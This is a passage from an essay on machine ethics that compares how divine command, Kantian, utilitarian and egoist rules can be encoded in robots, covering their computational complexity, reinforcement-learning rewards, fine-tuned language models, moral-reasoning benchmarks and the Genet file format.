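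The comparison with translation fails where the rules have no source text. The programmer supplied the figure of 0.001, the deadline for helping the sick and the decision to treat withholding as theft, none of which translates anything God is supposed to have said. A robot that relied on these and told Ada "God forbids it" would be misleading her.

Svegliato and colleagues found evidence that separating the rules from the task helps programmers implement the requirements they are given. They asked seven planning and robotics experts to give the simulated car some moral requirements in two ways. When the experts used a separate ethical framework, every resulting policy met the requirements, and the work took 24 minutes on average. When they changed the car's rewards instead, most policies failed in some way, and the work took 45 minutes. Seven people is a small sample, and the framework in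 this test was a list of duties with penalties, not the forbidden-state rule. The researchers had also already decided what the car ought to do, so the test covered only how easily and correctly the experts could encode those requirements.

### The Euthyphro dilemma

The oldest objection to the theory comes from Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*. Its modern form is the question of whether God commands acts because they are right, or whether they are right because God commands them. If they are already right, morality exists independently of the commands. If the commands make them right, God seems to have had no moral reason to choose these commands over others, and cruelty would be obligatory if God commanded it. *Euthyphro Dilemma* notes that the same problem arises for versions of the theory based on God's intentions, desires or emotions instead of commands.

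A programmer can run the same list of commands whether God's commands make acts right or God merely knows what is right. Even in the second case, a believer has an excellent reason to put the commands into a robot, much as a patient has reason to follow a good doctor. The difference matters when the code has to change. If God had reasons for forbidding theft, an interpreter can ask whether those reasons apply to a borrowed dose, and perhaps build them into the program. If the command alone made theft wrong and God had no reasons for it, the interpreter has nothing else to consult and must wait for a new command to settle a new case.

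The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the defenders' replies into four groups. One accepts that cruelty would be obligatory if God commanded it. This is the only reply that a bare list implements faithfully, since the program obeys whatever the list contains. The other three add something that would prevent terrible commands. One appeals to human nature, so that God's commands have to suit the kind of creatures we are. Another, named after the philosopher William Alston, makes God's character the standard of goodness, so that God's goodness doesn't consist in obeying his own commands. The last is Adams's modified theory, in which the commands come from a loving God. In *Precis of Finite and Infinite Goods*, Adams (2002) goes on to conceive of the highest good as God, so that finite things can be good by resembling God.

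These replies are strong as philosophy. If goodness doesn't depend on God's commands, God can have good reasons for giving them, and the commands can still create obligations. But the replies rely on facts about God that aren't in the program. To get the same protection, a designer would have to add a filter that rejects any command a loving God would not give. The filter would need its own account of what love rules out, perhaps a limit on the suffering the robot may cause. Critics would then say that the designer had accepted the first half of the dilemma, because the filter would be what stopped the robot from being cruel.

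A defender could say that the filter only checks whether a command came from God, and so doesn't overrule God. If a supposed command calls for cruelty, the sensible conclusion is that God never gave it, and the robot should delete it and obey the rest. Most believers would treat a misprinted Bible the same way, and this is a better design than blind obedience. But it lets the engineer reject any command that conflicts with their own view of love.

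Adams's theory also holds that if there is no loving God, then nothing is ethically wrong, obligatory *or permitted*. A decision rule can't express this, because it has to return some set of permitted actions even if the filter concludes that none of the commands came from a loving God. An empty set would forbid every action and a full set would permit every action, and on Adams's view both answers are false.

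## How much computation do the rules need, and do they always return an answer?

A rule that returns an empty set has finished running, but other rules may not get that far. Some depend on a question that no program can answer in every case. Others can be computed, but not in the time the robot has. In Ada's kitchen these failures look alike, because the robot stands there with the dose and does nothing, but they have different causes and remedies.

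### When no procedure exists

Powers describes the universal law test as checking whether a maxim is consistent with a set of background rules when everyone acts on it. First-order logic suits this test because its formulas can express claims about all individuals or about at least one. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no procedure can decide, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it is valid, meaning true under every interpretation. A statement is consistent exactly when its negation is not valid, so no procedure can always decide consistency either.

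A Kantian robot of this kind can fail to reach an answer only when the action is permissible. Kurt Gödel had already shown that every valid formula has a proof, so the robot can go through all possible proofs one by one. If the maxim leads to a contradiction, the robot will eventually find it and forbid the action. If there is no contradiction, it may search for ever and never permit the action.

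The designer could add a second search for a finite imaginary world in which all the statements are true, which would prove that they are consistent. But some consistent sets of statements are true only in infinite worlds. Suppose there is at least one lender, and every lender got the dose from an earlier lender. No finite group of lenders fits this description, because somebody would have to be first. The description also contains no contradiction, so both searches would run for ever.

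So the designer needs a time limit and a default. If the robot treats "no contradiction found within a minute" as permission, it will permit any bad maxim whose contradiction takes longer to find. Bringsjord and colleagues instead require a proof that an action is permissible. Their method eventually finds a proof if one exists, but if none exists, it may never establish that. When time runs out, their robot refrains and asks a human, which seems the safer default.

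A designer can guarantee that a program halts by giving every loop a fixed length. The utilitarian and forbidden-state rules can both be written this way for a finite Markov decision process. Turing also proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever halt, but this doesn't imply that every moral machine could run forever.

Utilitarianism becomes undecidable if the robot can't observe everything that matters, such as how ill Cleo is, and there is no limit on how far ahead it must look. The robot then has to act on probabilities about the state it is in, and no procedure can always find the best policy. An egoist robot has the same difficulty, since it faces the same uncertainty about Ada. With a discount factor, distant consequences count for almost nothing, so a program can still get as close to the best value as the designer likes.

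### Restricting the language

A designer can make the Kantian check decidable by replacing "everyone" with a list of people. With three people, "$x$ lies to $y$" becomes nine statements, one for each pair (including lying to oneself). Each is true or false, so a program has at most $2^9 = 512$ combinations to check. With ten people there are 100 statements and about $10^{30}$ combinations. Good software rarely has to check them all, but nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

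The shorter list can also change the verdict. If Ada is the only borrower on it, a law that every borrower lies produces only the one lie her robot is considering. Ben then has no reason to become suspicious, and the maxim passes.

Other restrictions limit what the designer can write. In 2013 Guido Governatori and colleagues presented a deontic logic whose rules allow exceptions and whose conclusions a program can compute quickly. But its operators apply only to simple statements and their negations, so a designer can write that returning this borrowed dose is obligatory but needs a separate rule for every other loan.

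### When a procedure takes too long

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input in the worst case. In linear time, doubling the input doubles the work. Polynomial time also includes growth such as $n^2$ or $n^3$, and people usually call a problem tractable if a program can solve it in polynomial time. The harder classes that matter here are:

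- NP, where a program can check the evidence for a "yes" answer in polynomial time, though finding that evidence may take much longer;
- co-NP, where the same is true of a "no" answer;
- PSPACE, where a polynomial amount of memory is enough but the time may be exponential.

A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

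Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, defined a condition that an action must satisfy under each of hedonism, consequentialism and deontology, and compared how long the conditions take to check. Hedonism's condition was the easiest to check, and the other two were equally complex. Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, report that both needed exponential time in the worst case.

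Lindner, Mattmueller and Nebel (2019) got a different result when they extended moral principles from single actions to whole plans. Their question was how hard it is to judge a plan that somebody has already produced:

| Principle | Complexity of judging a plan | What the program must check |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology of acts or goals | Linear time | Whether any act or goal is on a list of bad ones |
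| Avoiding harm | co-NP-complete | Whether leaving out some of the steps would have prevented a harm |
| Utilitarianism | PSPACE-complete | Whether any other plan could reach a better outcome |

Checking whether a plan avoids harm is hard because a plan with 20 steps has about a million subsets of steps that could be left out. The utilitarian check is harder still because it has to cover plans that nobody has proposed.

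The two sets of results probably answer different questions, although Stenseke and Balkenius describe them as conflicting. The linear-time result assumes that each action comes with a label saying whether it is bad, so the program only reads the labels. This is close to looking up "theft" in a divine command code after somebody has decided whether withholding a loan counts as theft. The result doesn't apply to Kant's universal law test, which requires the program to compute the label.

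Utilitarianism also takes little computation if the robot is given the total value of each of its $n$ possible actions, since it only has to compare $n$ values to find the best one. But the number of options grows quickly when actions can be combined. Suppose Ada's robot has 30 possible errands and can do any selection of them. The value of a selection needn't be the sum of the values of its errands, since fetching two medicines that interact may be worse than fetching neither. There are $2^{30} - 1$ selections, or just over a billion, and evaluating them all at one per second would take 34 years. If the order of the errands matters too, four errands give 64 possible plans instead of 15.

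Prediction can also take a lot of computation. A Bayesian network represents how events make other events more or less likely. Computing an exact probability in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, and so is approximating one to a guaranteed accuracy. The computation is easy in networks with a simple structure, such as a chain in which each event depends only on the one before. But the designer can't use a chain if the causes of Cleo's illness don't form one.

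Egoism doesn't require adding up other people's utilities, but Ada's robot still has to predict what those people will do. If Ben has a robot too, Ada's may need to predict what Ben's predicts about it, and so on. If it considers four possible models of the other robot at each of four levels, it has $4^4 = 256$ planning problems to solve. Each is PSPACE-complete when the robots can't observe everything and plan a limited number of steps ahead. People seem to manage with much less computation. Colin Camerer and colleagues estimated in 2004, from data on a variety of games, that players reason about 1.5 levels deep on average.

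### Storing the answers as rules

Programs can avoid some of this work by storing their conclusions. Stenseke and Balkenius simulated ten situations whose actions had values drawn at random between −40 and 40. One algorithm tried every action, then searched all the recorded values at each decision. Another also tried every action but stored the best one as a rule of the form "in this situation, do this". Over 300 decisions both settled on the best actions, and the one with rules used a twentieth of the resources. A third algorithm, which took the first action it found with a positive value, was also much faster than the first but got worse results.

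The rules save computation, but this has little to do with duty, because they are stored utilitarian answers. They remain correct only because the values in the simulation never change. The algorithm also had to try every action once to learn its value, including those worth −40. A care robot can't be allowed to learn the effects of withholding medicine by trying it.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

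Some claims about how long moral reasoning must take need revising, because OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in work released on October 26, 2026. Under that hypothesis, 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, takes exponential time in the worst case. Lance Fortnow (October 2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the result came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic (October 2026) posted its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*.

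NP-hardness and PSPACE-hardness don't depend on the hypothesis. They mean that every problem in the class can be translated into the hard problem, so a fast method for the hard problem would give a fast method for all of them. Judging plans by the utilitarian principle is therefore still PSPACE-complete. P versus NP, the question of whether NP-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time, remains open. But any argument that relies on the hypothesis to show that some moral problem must take exponential time has lost its support.

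The count for the errands does not depend on the hypothesis. If each selection can have any value, a program that skips one may miss the best. Guaranteeing the best selection with fewer checks requires some information about the values, for instance that most errands don't affect each other.

### Counting the operations

A designer also wants to know how long a particular program will take. Svegliato and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of operations for the forbidden-state rule, and Nashed and colleagues give one for the act utilitarian constraint:

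$$\text{forbidden states: } 2|S||A||F| \qquad\quad \text{act utilitarian: } |A||S|\big(3|A||M||S||S_i|^2 + 3\big)$$

$|S|$, $|A|$ and $|F|$ are the numbers of states, actions and forbidden states, $|M|$ is the number of other agents in the moral community, and $|S_i|$ is the number of states each of them can be in. Suppose the machine has 100 states, 2 actions and 10 forbidden states, and there are 4 other agents with 100 states each. Then the bounds are

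$$2 \times 100 \times 2 \times 10 = 4{,}000$$

$$2 \times 100 \times (3 \times 2 \times 4 \times 100 \times 100^2 + 3) = 4{,}800{,}000{,}600$$

The utilitarian bound is 1.2 million times larger. To value one action for one person, the program has to consider a million combinations of 100 situations the person may be in now, 100 states the machine may reach and 100 situations the person may end up in. Counting only one person, as an egoist would, only divides the bound by four.

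Even so, 4.8 billion operations take about five seconds at a billion per second. Nashed and colleagues generated policies for problems of about this size in under one second. Most of the probabilities in their models are zero (a car that moves up one place in the queue can't also end up at the back), and the program skips those cases. The bound also assumes that the totals for both actions are recalculated each time one of them is tested. Storing the totals would halve the bound.

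Both bounds are polynomial, which is consistent with the PSPACE result for utilitarianism because the results use different measures of input size. Nashed and colleagues count states, while planning problems usually describe the world by a list of facts, and 20 yes-or-no facts give over a million states. If the machine and the four other agents each had that many states, the utilitarian bound would be about $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, or nearly two billion years at the same speed. The forbidden-state rule would need about 37 minutes even if half of the states were forbidden. In practice, the designer of a utilitarian machine has to keep the list of facts short or rely on most of the probabilities being zero.

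### When a rule permits nothing

The remaining failure has nothing to do with speed. A program may finish immediately and report that no action is permissible.

| Rule | Can it permit nothing? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | No | Some action has the highest total |
| Egoism | No | Some action is best for the ego |
| Golden Rule limit on losses | Yes | Every action may cost somebody too much |
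| Universal law test | Yes | Every maxim the designer wrote may fail |
| Humanity formula | Yes | Every action may use someone who is not an end |
| Forbidden states | Yes | Every action may carry some risk, even one in a thousand |

The first two answers assume a finite number of actions. If Ada could put off selling a painting for as long as she liked, and its value to her always rose by more than the delay cost her, no date would be best and the egoist rule would permit none of them. Real robots have deadlines, so this rarely matters in practice. If the universal law test permitted no action, a Kantian would probably blame the designer for wording the maxims badly, because Kant held that duties can't genuinely conflict.

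Utilitarianism always returns an answer, but Nashed and colleagues argue that returning none can be better, because it gives developers a reason to stop and ask whether an autonomous system is the right solution at all. In one version of their lane-merging problem, some states carried an extra risk of an accident. With a tolerance below 0.50, every action in at least one state put another driver at too much risk under the Golden Rule constraint, so it produced no policy. A utilitarian constraint would have selected the least bad action and let the car drive.

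Svegliato and colleagues say developers should then reconsider the system's moral implications, and may change the model or the ethical requirements if that seems safe. Raising the tolerance is the easiest change. But in the version with accidents, every tolerance of 0.50 or more produced a car that never gives way, just like a car with no ethical constraint. Developers who raised the tolerance only until the error message disappeared would have removed the constraint's whole effect.

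The argument for refusing is also much stronger before deployment than afterwards. A manufacturer can decide not to sell a car, but a car already on a motorway still obstructs other drivers if it stops deciding. If Ada's robot finds no permitted action and does nothing until midnight, Ben still doesn't have his medicine. The default code counts that as theft, so the robot has broken the code by refusing to act. A designer therefore needs to check every state in advance, as these planning methods do, and give the robot something safe to do in situations missing from the model.

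### Criterion of rightness and decision procedure

Many consequentialists hold that a theory can be true even if nobody can work out which action it requires. They distinguish a criterion of rightness, which specifies what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is a way of deciding what to do. *Deontology* cites the philosopher Peter Railton's version of the distinction. Objective consequentialism defines the right act as the one that produces the most value, without requiring anyone to calculate which act that is. Subjective consequentialism requires us to try to determine that act whenever we face a choice, and then do it.

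Ord (2005) considers whether this reply implies that consequentialists should avoid calculation altogether, since they should decide in whatever way has the best results. The robot that stores its answers as rules already avoids some calculation. A designer might go further and give Ada's robot the rule "return what you borrow", on the grounds that robots with this rule do more good over the years than robots that try to add up everyone's utilities. Unlike a rule utilitarian, this designer would still hold that giving Cleo the dose is the right act.

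A designer can test a few candidate procedures in simulation and choose the one that does the most good, without claiming that nothing better exists. This answers the objection that choosing a procedure only moves the calculation. The objection would be serious if the designer had to find the best procedure, because that would mean comparing every procedure the robot could follow, which is harder than comparing three actions.

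Another argument relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can". If a robot can't find the best of a billion plans, it seems wrong to say that it ought to carry out that plan. But "can" has two senses. Anyone with working fingers can open a safe by dialling the right numbers, though someone who doesn't know them can't open it on purpose. A consequentialist needs only the first sense for the criterion of right action, and can use the second to decide whether to blame anyone.

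The distinction helps theories meant to guide people directly less. Kant thought that ordinary people could use his test without special learning, so he could hardly accept that nobody can apply it. Undecidability may not threaten his test, though, because it concerns first-order logic as a whole, and the maxims people act on are short. A command also seems pointless if nobody can tell whether they are obeying it, so for divine command theory, hard cases are a reason to ask for clearer commands or better interpreters.

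Intractability therefore counts against using act utilitarianism or egoism as a procedure in large problems, but it doesn't show that either is false. If a robot follows a fast substitute for a theory, its maker can promise only that the substitute did well in tests, not that each action is right by that theory. Stenseke and Balkenius suggest that a dilemma's complexity may sometimes be a reason to choose a strategy even when there is no moral reason to prefer it. That seems right for a robot with two seconds to act, but its owner should know that the strategy was chosen for speed.

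## What happens when the theories are given to learning systems and language models?

A trained system is also a fast substitute for a theory, and nobody writes out the rule it follows. Developers can give such a system a moral theory in two ways. They can turn the theory into a reward, so that training strengthens behaviour that scores well, or they can leave the training unchanged and describe the theory in the instructions that a language model (a program trained to continue text) reads each time someone uses it.

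### Selfish, utilitarian and deontological rewards

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, took the reward route with simple learning programs that played repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Let $r_M$ be the points that a program $M$ wins in a round and $r_O$ the points that its opponent $O$ wins. Three of their rewards were

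$$R_{\text{selfish}} = r_M \qquad\qquad R_{\text{utilitarian}} = r_M + r_O$$

$$R_{\text{deontological}} = \begin{cases} -\xi & \text{if } M \text{ defects and } O \text{ cooperated in the previous round} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The penalty $\xi$ is 5. According to a footnote, selfishness can be a moral choice ("rational egotism"), so the first reward is a version of ethical egoism.

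Each program kept a table of eight numbers, one for each of its two actions in each of the four situations that the players' last moves could produce. After every round it adjusted the number for the action $a$ it had just taken in situation $s$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, the number moves 1% of the way towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation, $s'$. All the numbers start at 0, so the first time the deontological program defects against a cooperator, its number for that action falls to −0.05.

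In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 2 each, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 1. After 10,000 rounds, the selfish program defected against everyone. The utilitarian and deontological programs always cooperated, so they got 3 each when paired with each other but only 1 against the selfish program, which got 4.

Cooperating with a defector is correct for the utilitarian program, because it produces a total of 5, while defecting back produces only 4. The deontological program has no such reason to cooperate, because its reward is 0 both for cooperating and for defecting against a defector. The numbers for the two actions therefore stay tied at 0 whenever the opponent has just defected, and the program's choice presumably depends on how its code breaks ties. Tennant and colleagues conclude that this reward leads to cooperative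 behaviour that others can easily exploit, but the reward itself neither encourages nor discourages putting up with exploitation.

The same selfish reward led to more cooperation in other games. In Chicken, the selfish program cooperated with the utilitarian and deontological ones in over 40% of runs. In Stag Hunt, where the best response to a cooperator is to cooperate, it did so in over 55%.

### Training a language model on the same rewards

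In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) then used these rewards, with $\xi$ lowered to 3, to fine-tune (further train) Gemma2-2b-it, a small language model from Google. The model read a table of payoffs and each player's last move, and had to answer "action1" or "action2". Any other answer received a reward of −6. The prompt never mentioned cooperation or the Prisoner's Dilemma, in case the model had memorised what people say about them.

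If the opponent cooperated in the previous round, the rewards are as follows:

| This round | Selfish | Utilitarian | Deontological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Only the model cooperates | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Only the opponent cooperates | 4 | 4 | −3 |
| Both defect | 1 | 2 | −3 |

If the opponent defected in the previous round, the deontological column is 0 throughout.

The main training opponent played tit-for-tat, copying the other player's last move. With the selfish reward, the model learned to defect. With the utilitarian reward it learned to cooperate, and with the deontological reward it almost completely stopped defecting against cooperators. A model trained on the selfish reward for 500 episodes and then on a moral one for another 500 partly unlearned its selfish strategy.

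The selfish model did not serve its own interests very well. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects gets 4 points in the first round and 1 in every later round, while one who always cooperates gets 3 each time, so the defector is behind after two rounds. The training probably rewarded each move separately, so it did not penalize the model for the points that defecting would lose it in later rounds.

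### Did the lessons carry over?

Tennant and colleagues tested the models on four other games, with the actions renamed "action3" and "action4". In all four, the deontological model almost never defected against a cooperator, though it mostly defected against defectors.

The utilitarian model cooperated nearly all the time, even where this was bad for everyone. In a game called Defective Coordination, each player gets 4 if both defect, 1 if both cooperate, and nothing if they choose differently. The test opponent moved at random, so a utilitarian should defect, for an expected total of 4 rather than 1. Tennant and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned simply to cooperate, because cooperating always gave the highest total in the game it trained on.

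Other tests suggest that the models partly learned to pick particular labels. When the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the selfish model kept choosing "action2" and so looked very moral, while the models trained with moral rewards looked worse. Renaming the actions "action3" and "action4" doesn't fully remove this problem, because "action3" still comes first and still means cooperating. Labels can't be the whole explanation, since the deontological model's choices depended on what its opponent had done. But when a prompt replaced the payoffs with a choice between cleaning the house with a flatmate and waiting for the flatmate to do it, the models answered much more randomly.

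An and Du (2025), in *MoralReason*, object that the test games were too similar to the training game to prove that the model had generalised, and that the method trains only the final choice, not the reasoning behind it. They instead use a dataset that adds examples of reasoning under particular moral frameworks to 680 ambiguous scenarios.

### How much Kant is in the deontological reward?

Tennant and colleagues cite Kant for their deontological reward, but it uses little of his theory. The reward depends only on two moves, not on the model's maxim or what would happen if everyone acted on it. A model that cooperates out of respect for its partner therefore gets the same score as one that cooperates for any other reason. The reward also stops protecting anyone who has just defected, whereas Kant did not think that one lie by a person would entitle everybody to lie to them.

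The reward is closer in form to a divine command code with a single command. As with the command against theft, somebody must decide what the words cover. Ben cooperated by lending Ada the dose, so the robot must not defect against him. If defecting means failing to return the dose, both keeping it and giving it to Cleo earn the penalty. If it means cheating Ben for Ada's benefit, only keeping the dose earns the penalty.

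The utilitarian reward is closer to its theory, since it adds up everybody's points. But the game has only two players, and the researchers wrote the payoffs themselves. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that the model has to observe both players' payoffs or estimate them reliably, which would be hard in Ada's kitchen. They had already described the agents in their 2023 study as "very simplified forms of ethical systems".

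### Instructions and MoReBench

Written instructions don't need payoffs and can be very short. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) made a model "deontological" by telling it that the rightness of an action depends on how well it follows norms. The instruction doesn't specify which norms, so a gangster loyal to his gang's code could accept it.

Tennant and colleagues also tried telling their untrained Gemma model to care about a moral value. The instruction had no visible effect, because the model usually failed to answer with a permitted action. Larger models can follow the format, and *MoReBench* (2025) measures how well they reason when given a named theory.

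The main benchmark has 1,000 moral dilemmas and 23,018 criteria that experts in moral philosophy wrote for judging the answers. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, and a negative weight marks something that a good answer avoids. The score is the share of the total weight that an answer satisfies:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{weight of satisfied criteria}}{\text{weight of all criteria}}$$

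Both sums ignore minus signs, and an answer satisfies a negative criterion by avoiding what it describes. In one dilemma, a climbing team must decide whether to continue its research when a member shows signs of altitude sickness. Reaching a clear conclusion is worth +3, considering the risk to the team's funding +2, and recommending that the team leave the sick climber behind with a friend −3. If these were the only criteria, an answer that reached a clear conclusion, did not consider the funding and did not recommend leaving the climber behind would score $100 \times 6/8 = 75$. Another language model judges whether each answer meets each criterion, and it agrees with human experts about as well as they agree with each other.

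A separate set of 150 dilemmas tests five theories, with 30 dilemmas for each. The prompt names a theory and defines it in a paragraph, and the experts write the criteria from the standpoint of that theory. The Kantian definition includes both the universal law test and the humanity formula. The researchers scored the final answers of 14 models as well as their thinking traces, the text a model produces while working towards an answer:

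| Theory | Thinking traces, average | Final answers, average | Final answers, worst and best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | 65.9 | 77.4 | 70.4 to 81.3 |
| Benthamite act utilitarianism | 64.8 | 76.0 | 66.4 to 81.8 |
| Gauthierian contractarianism | 56.7 | 68.8 | 55.0 to 78.3 |

Models did best on Kant and Bentham, perhaps because academics have written so much about them. The lower scores for thinking traces call for some caution, because companies often publish only summaries of the traces. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 33.3 for its utilitarian traces and 75.5 for its utilitarian answers, a gap that may be due more to the summaries than to the model.

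The scores may also underrate the models. The main benchmark requires criteria to be general enough to fit most good answers, but Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, found that 44% of its human-written sets of criteria did not meet this requirement. Rewriting them raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

A more basic limitation is that the scores measure how well a model raises and connects the right considerations. In a check on the main benchmark, experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions about the same dilemmas, and the arguments on each side scored almost equally well. This is sensible in a test of reasoning about hard cases, but it means that a high score doesn't show that a model reached the verdict its theory requires.

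### Does a model follow the theory or use its vocabulary?

Language models can easily use the vocabulary of ethical theories. The prompt in *Where Paths Split* (2026) requires a verdict followed by a one-sentence explanation that begins "From a [ethical framework] perspective". Any model that can follow instructions will name a theory, whether or not the theory affected the verdict. Labels that models choose for themselves have the same problem. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that models from five companies mostly label their own reasoning utilitarian or deontological, and that longer thinking shifts these labels in different directions for different models.

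There is some evidence that language models do more than repeat a theory's vocabulary. *MoReBench* gives no credit just for mentioning Kant, but the models still satisfied about three quarters of the Kantian criteria by weight. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) describes a deontological and a utilitarian chatbot, both built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A validation study found that their responses reliably matched the intended principles.

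Two studies from October 2026 are less encouraging. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) tests steering vectors, a method that falls between training a model and giving it instructions. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its answers in some direction. The study built vectors for Kantian deontology and act utilitarianism in three models, and graded answers on whether they applied a theory, with no credit for naming it or agreeing with its verdict. If the two vectors are interchangeable, the Kantian vector's effect is apparently not specific to Kant.

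De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Google model to argue about 156 dilemmas from classic novels. For each dilemma the model wrote arguments under five theories, including Kant's and utilitarianism, then compared its own arguments in pairs and received a reward for the better ones. After training it used "must" and "should" far more often, and 86% of the tracked stylistic features had moved in the same direction under all five theories. Under Kantian prompts, Kantian vocabulary fell from 21.9 to 18.9 words per thousand. So the model learned a single confident style for every theory. It also became less likely to change its verdict when the researchers reversed the order of the options, but its accuracy in picking the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The experiment shows that a model's arguments can become more decisive in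 tone without its judgement improving. Because the reward was for arguing well in general, the experiment doesn't show that a model can't learn to reason like Kant.

Verdicts also depend on how the prompt is worded. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tested several models on the footbridge case without assigning them a theory. OpenAI's o3-mini approved of pushing the man in 2% of its answers to the original prompt and 71% to a reworded one. Using only one of these prompts would have been misleading about how utilitarian the model is.

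A better test would change a fact that matters to only one theory. Suppose researchers tell a model to reason as an act utilitarian about the borrowed dose, then reduce the benefit to Cleo from 9 to 4. Giving her the dose would then score 5, less than the 6 for keeping it, so the model should switch from helping Cleo to lying to Ben. A model that reasons as a Kantian should recommend returning the dose both times. If the utilitarian version discusses everyone's welfare but still won't recommend the lie, it is using the theory's vocabulary without applying its rule. Its makers may well prefer that behavior, but they should not call the model utilitarian.

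### Egoism and divine command theory

Researchers rarely give language models egoism or divine command theory. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) prompts 12 open models with care ethics, contractarianism, deontology, pluralism and utilitarianism. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) uses deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The five theories in *MoReBench* and the five that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues use also include neither egoism nor divine command theory.

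The closest substitutes for egoism are Tennant and colleagues' selfish reward and *MoReBench*'s version of Gauthier's theory, which requires obedience to rules that self-interested bargainers would accept. An egoist could break such a rule whenever doing so served their own interests. A proper test would also have to specify whose interests count, because a model told to "act in your own interest" might apply the instruction to itself, its user or the company that made it.

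*Western, Religious or Spiritual* (2023) comes closer to divine command theory. One of its prompts asks whether organising animal fights "because of a divine command" is morally acceptable. This tests whether a model accepts a command as a justification, not whether it can work out what follows from a code. A model told only to obey God would first have to choose a religion and an interpretation. Its training data probably includes plenty of scripture and commentary, so it could answer fluently without anyone noticing the choice.

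### What training gains and loses

The main gain from giving a language model written instructions is that nobody has to add a maxim or a utility to the description of every case. Singh had to define a lie and add a convention of trust before a program could condemn lying, and Lindner and Bentzen had to list which events were good or bad for whom. A language model can read that Ada borrowed a dose and work out that a promise is involved. Zhu and Lazar provide some evidence that models do this well. They asked models to write criteria for judging answers to dilemmas, as human experts had done. Three leading models' criteria captured between 83.6% and 89.0% of the content of the experts' criteria.

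Developers lose a rule they can inspect. In the 2023 study, anyone could read the eight numbers in a program's table and see exactly what it would do. Fine-tuning Gemma trained roughly 100 million parameters, equal to about 5% of the model's two billion, and none of them corresponds to "do not defect against a cooperator". Instructions are readable, but they only describe what the developer wants the model to do.

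The thinking trace is a partial replacement. *MoReBench* replaced models' traces with arguments by human experts. Models changed their choice in fewer than 10% of cases when the expert argued for the action they had already chosen, and in 81% to 92% when the expert argued for the opposite action. So the text of a trace can strongly affect what a model does, which makes it worth reading. But this doesn't prove that a trace the model wrote itself mentions everything that influenced its choice.

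Developers also lose any guarantee that the trained system follows the theory. The forbidden-state rule covers every state in the designer's model, including untested ones, but with a trained system developers have only test results to go on. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) notes that language models' verdicts on dilemmas typically vary when researchers repeat the same question. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) put language models in repeated games with an explicit moral context, and the models often failed to act on that context, particularly when doing so would lower their payoffs.

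A designer could have a language model describe the situation and a hand-written program apply the theory. The program would follow its rule every time, and people could inspect it, but this would not guarantee that the description is accurate. If Ben only lent Ada the dose and the model describes it as a gift, the program will correctly apply the command against theft to that description and let her keep the dose.

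## Can all four theories be written in one format, and do their verdicts differ?

A hand-written program can keep its ethical theory in a separate file, so that an owner can change the theory without changing the rest of the program. Rautenbach and Keet designed a format for such files, called Genet (from "general ethical theory"), and wrote utilitarianism, egoism, Kantianism and Christian divine command theory in it.

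Their first reason was that a robot with one built-in theory will act against the views of every owner who holds a different one. Their second was that storing people's opinions on particular questions, such as the latest week at which abortion is permissible, might take gigabytes for each person, whereas a file describing a theory takes up a few kilobytes.

### The fields of a Genet file

Genet has three layers. The general model lists the fields that any theory has. A base theory, such as egoism, fills in some of them. A theory instance, such as "Mia's egoism", belongs to a particular person, family or firm and fills in the rest. The main fields are:

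- the agent, meaning the principal on whose behalf the machine reasons;
- the kinds of moral patient, which can be any combination of humans, other animals, nature and other sentient beings;
- consequentiality, a yes-or-no entry for whether the theory judges actions by their consequences;
- the principles, each of which names something, marks it as good or bad, and applies to the agent, to the other patients or to everyone;
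- two influence thresholds, one for alcohol and drugs and one for outside events such as a bereavement.

The choice of agent can change what a machine does. Rautenbach and Keet imagine a smart home that detects a husband abusing his wife. The home may call the police if the agent is the family, but it may protect the husband by not calling if he is the agent. The machine itself can't be the agent, so nobody has to decide what is good for it.

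The thresholds set how far a person can be under an influence before their requests lose weight. With alcohol, for example, a threshold of 0% means a single sip reduces a request's weight, while 100% means no amount of drinking does. The thresholds are an unusual addition, since none of the four theories mentions them.

### Four theories in four files

| File | Judges | Moral patients | Principles |
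|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Consequences | Humans | Satisfying five needs is good, for everyone |
| Egoism | Consequences | Humans | Satisfying the same five needs is good, for the agent |
| Divine command | Actions | Humans, other animals, nature | Respecting parents is good; blasphemy, killing, adultery, theft and lying are bad |
| Kantianism | Actions | Humans | "universallyWillable" is good; "mereMeans" is bad |

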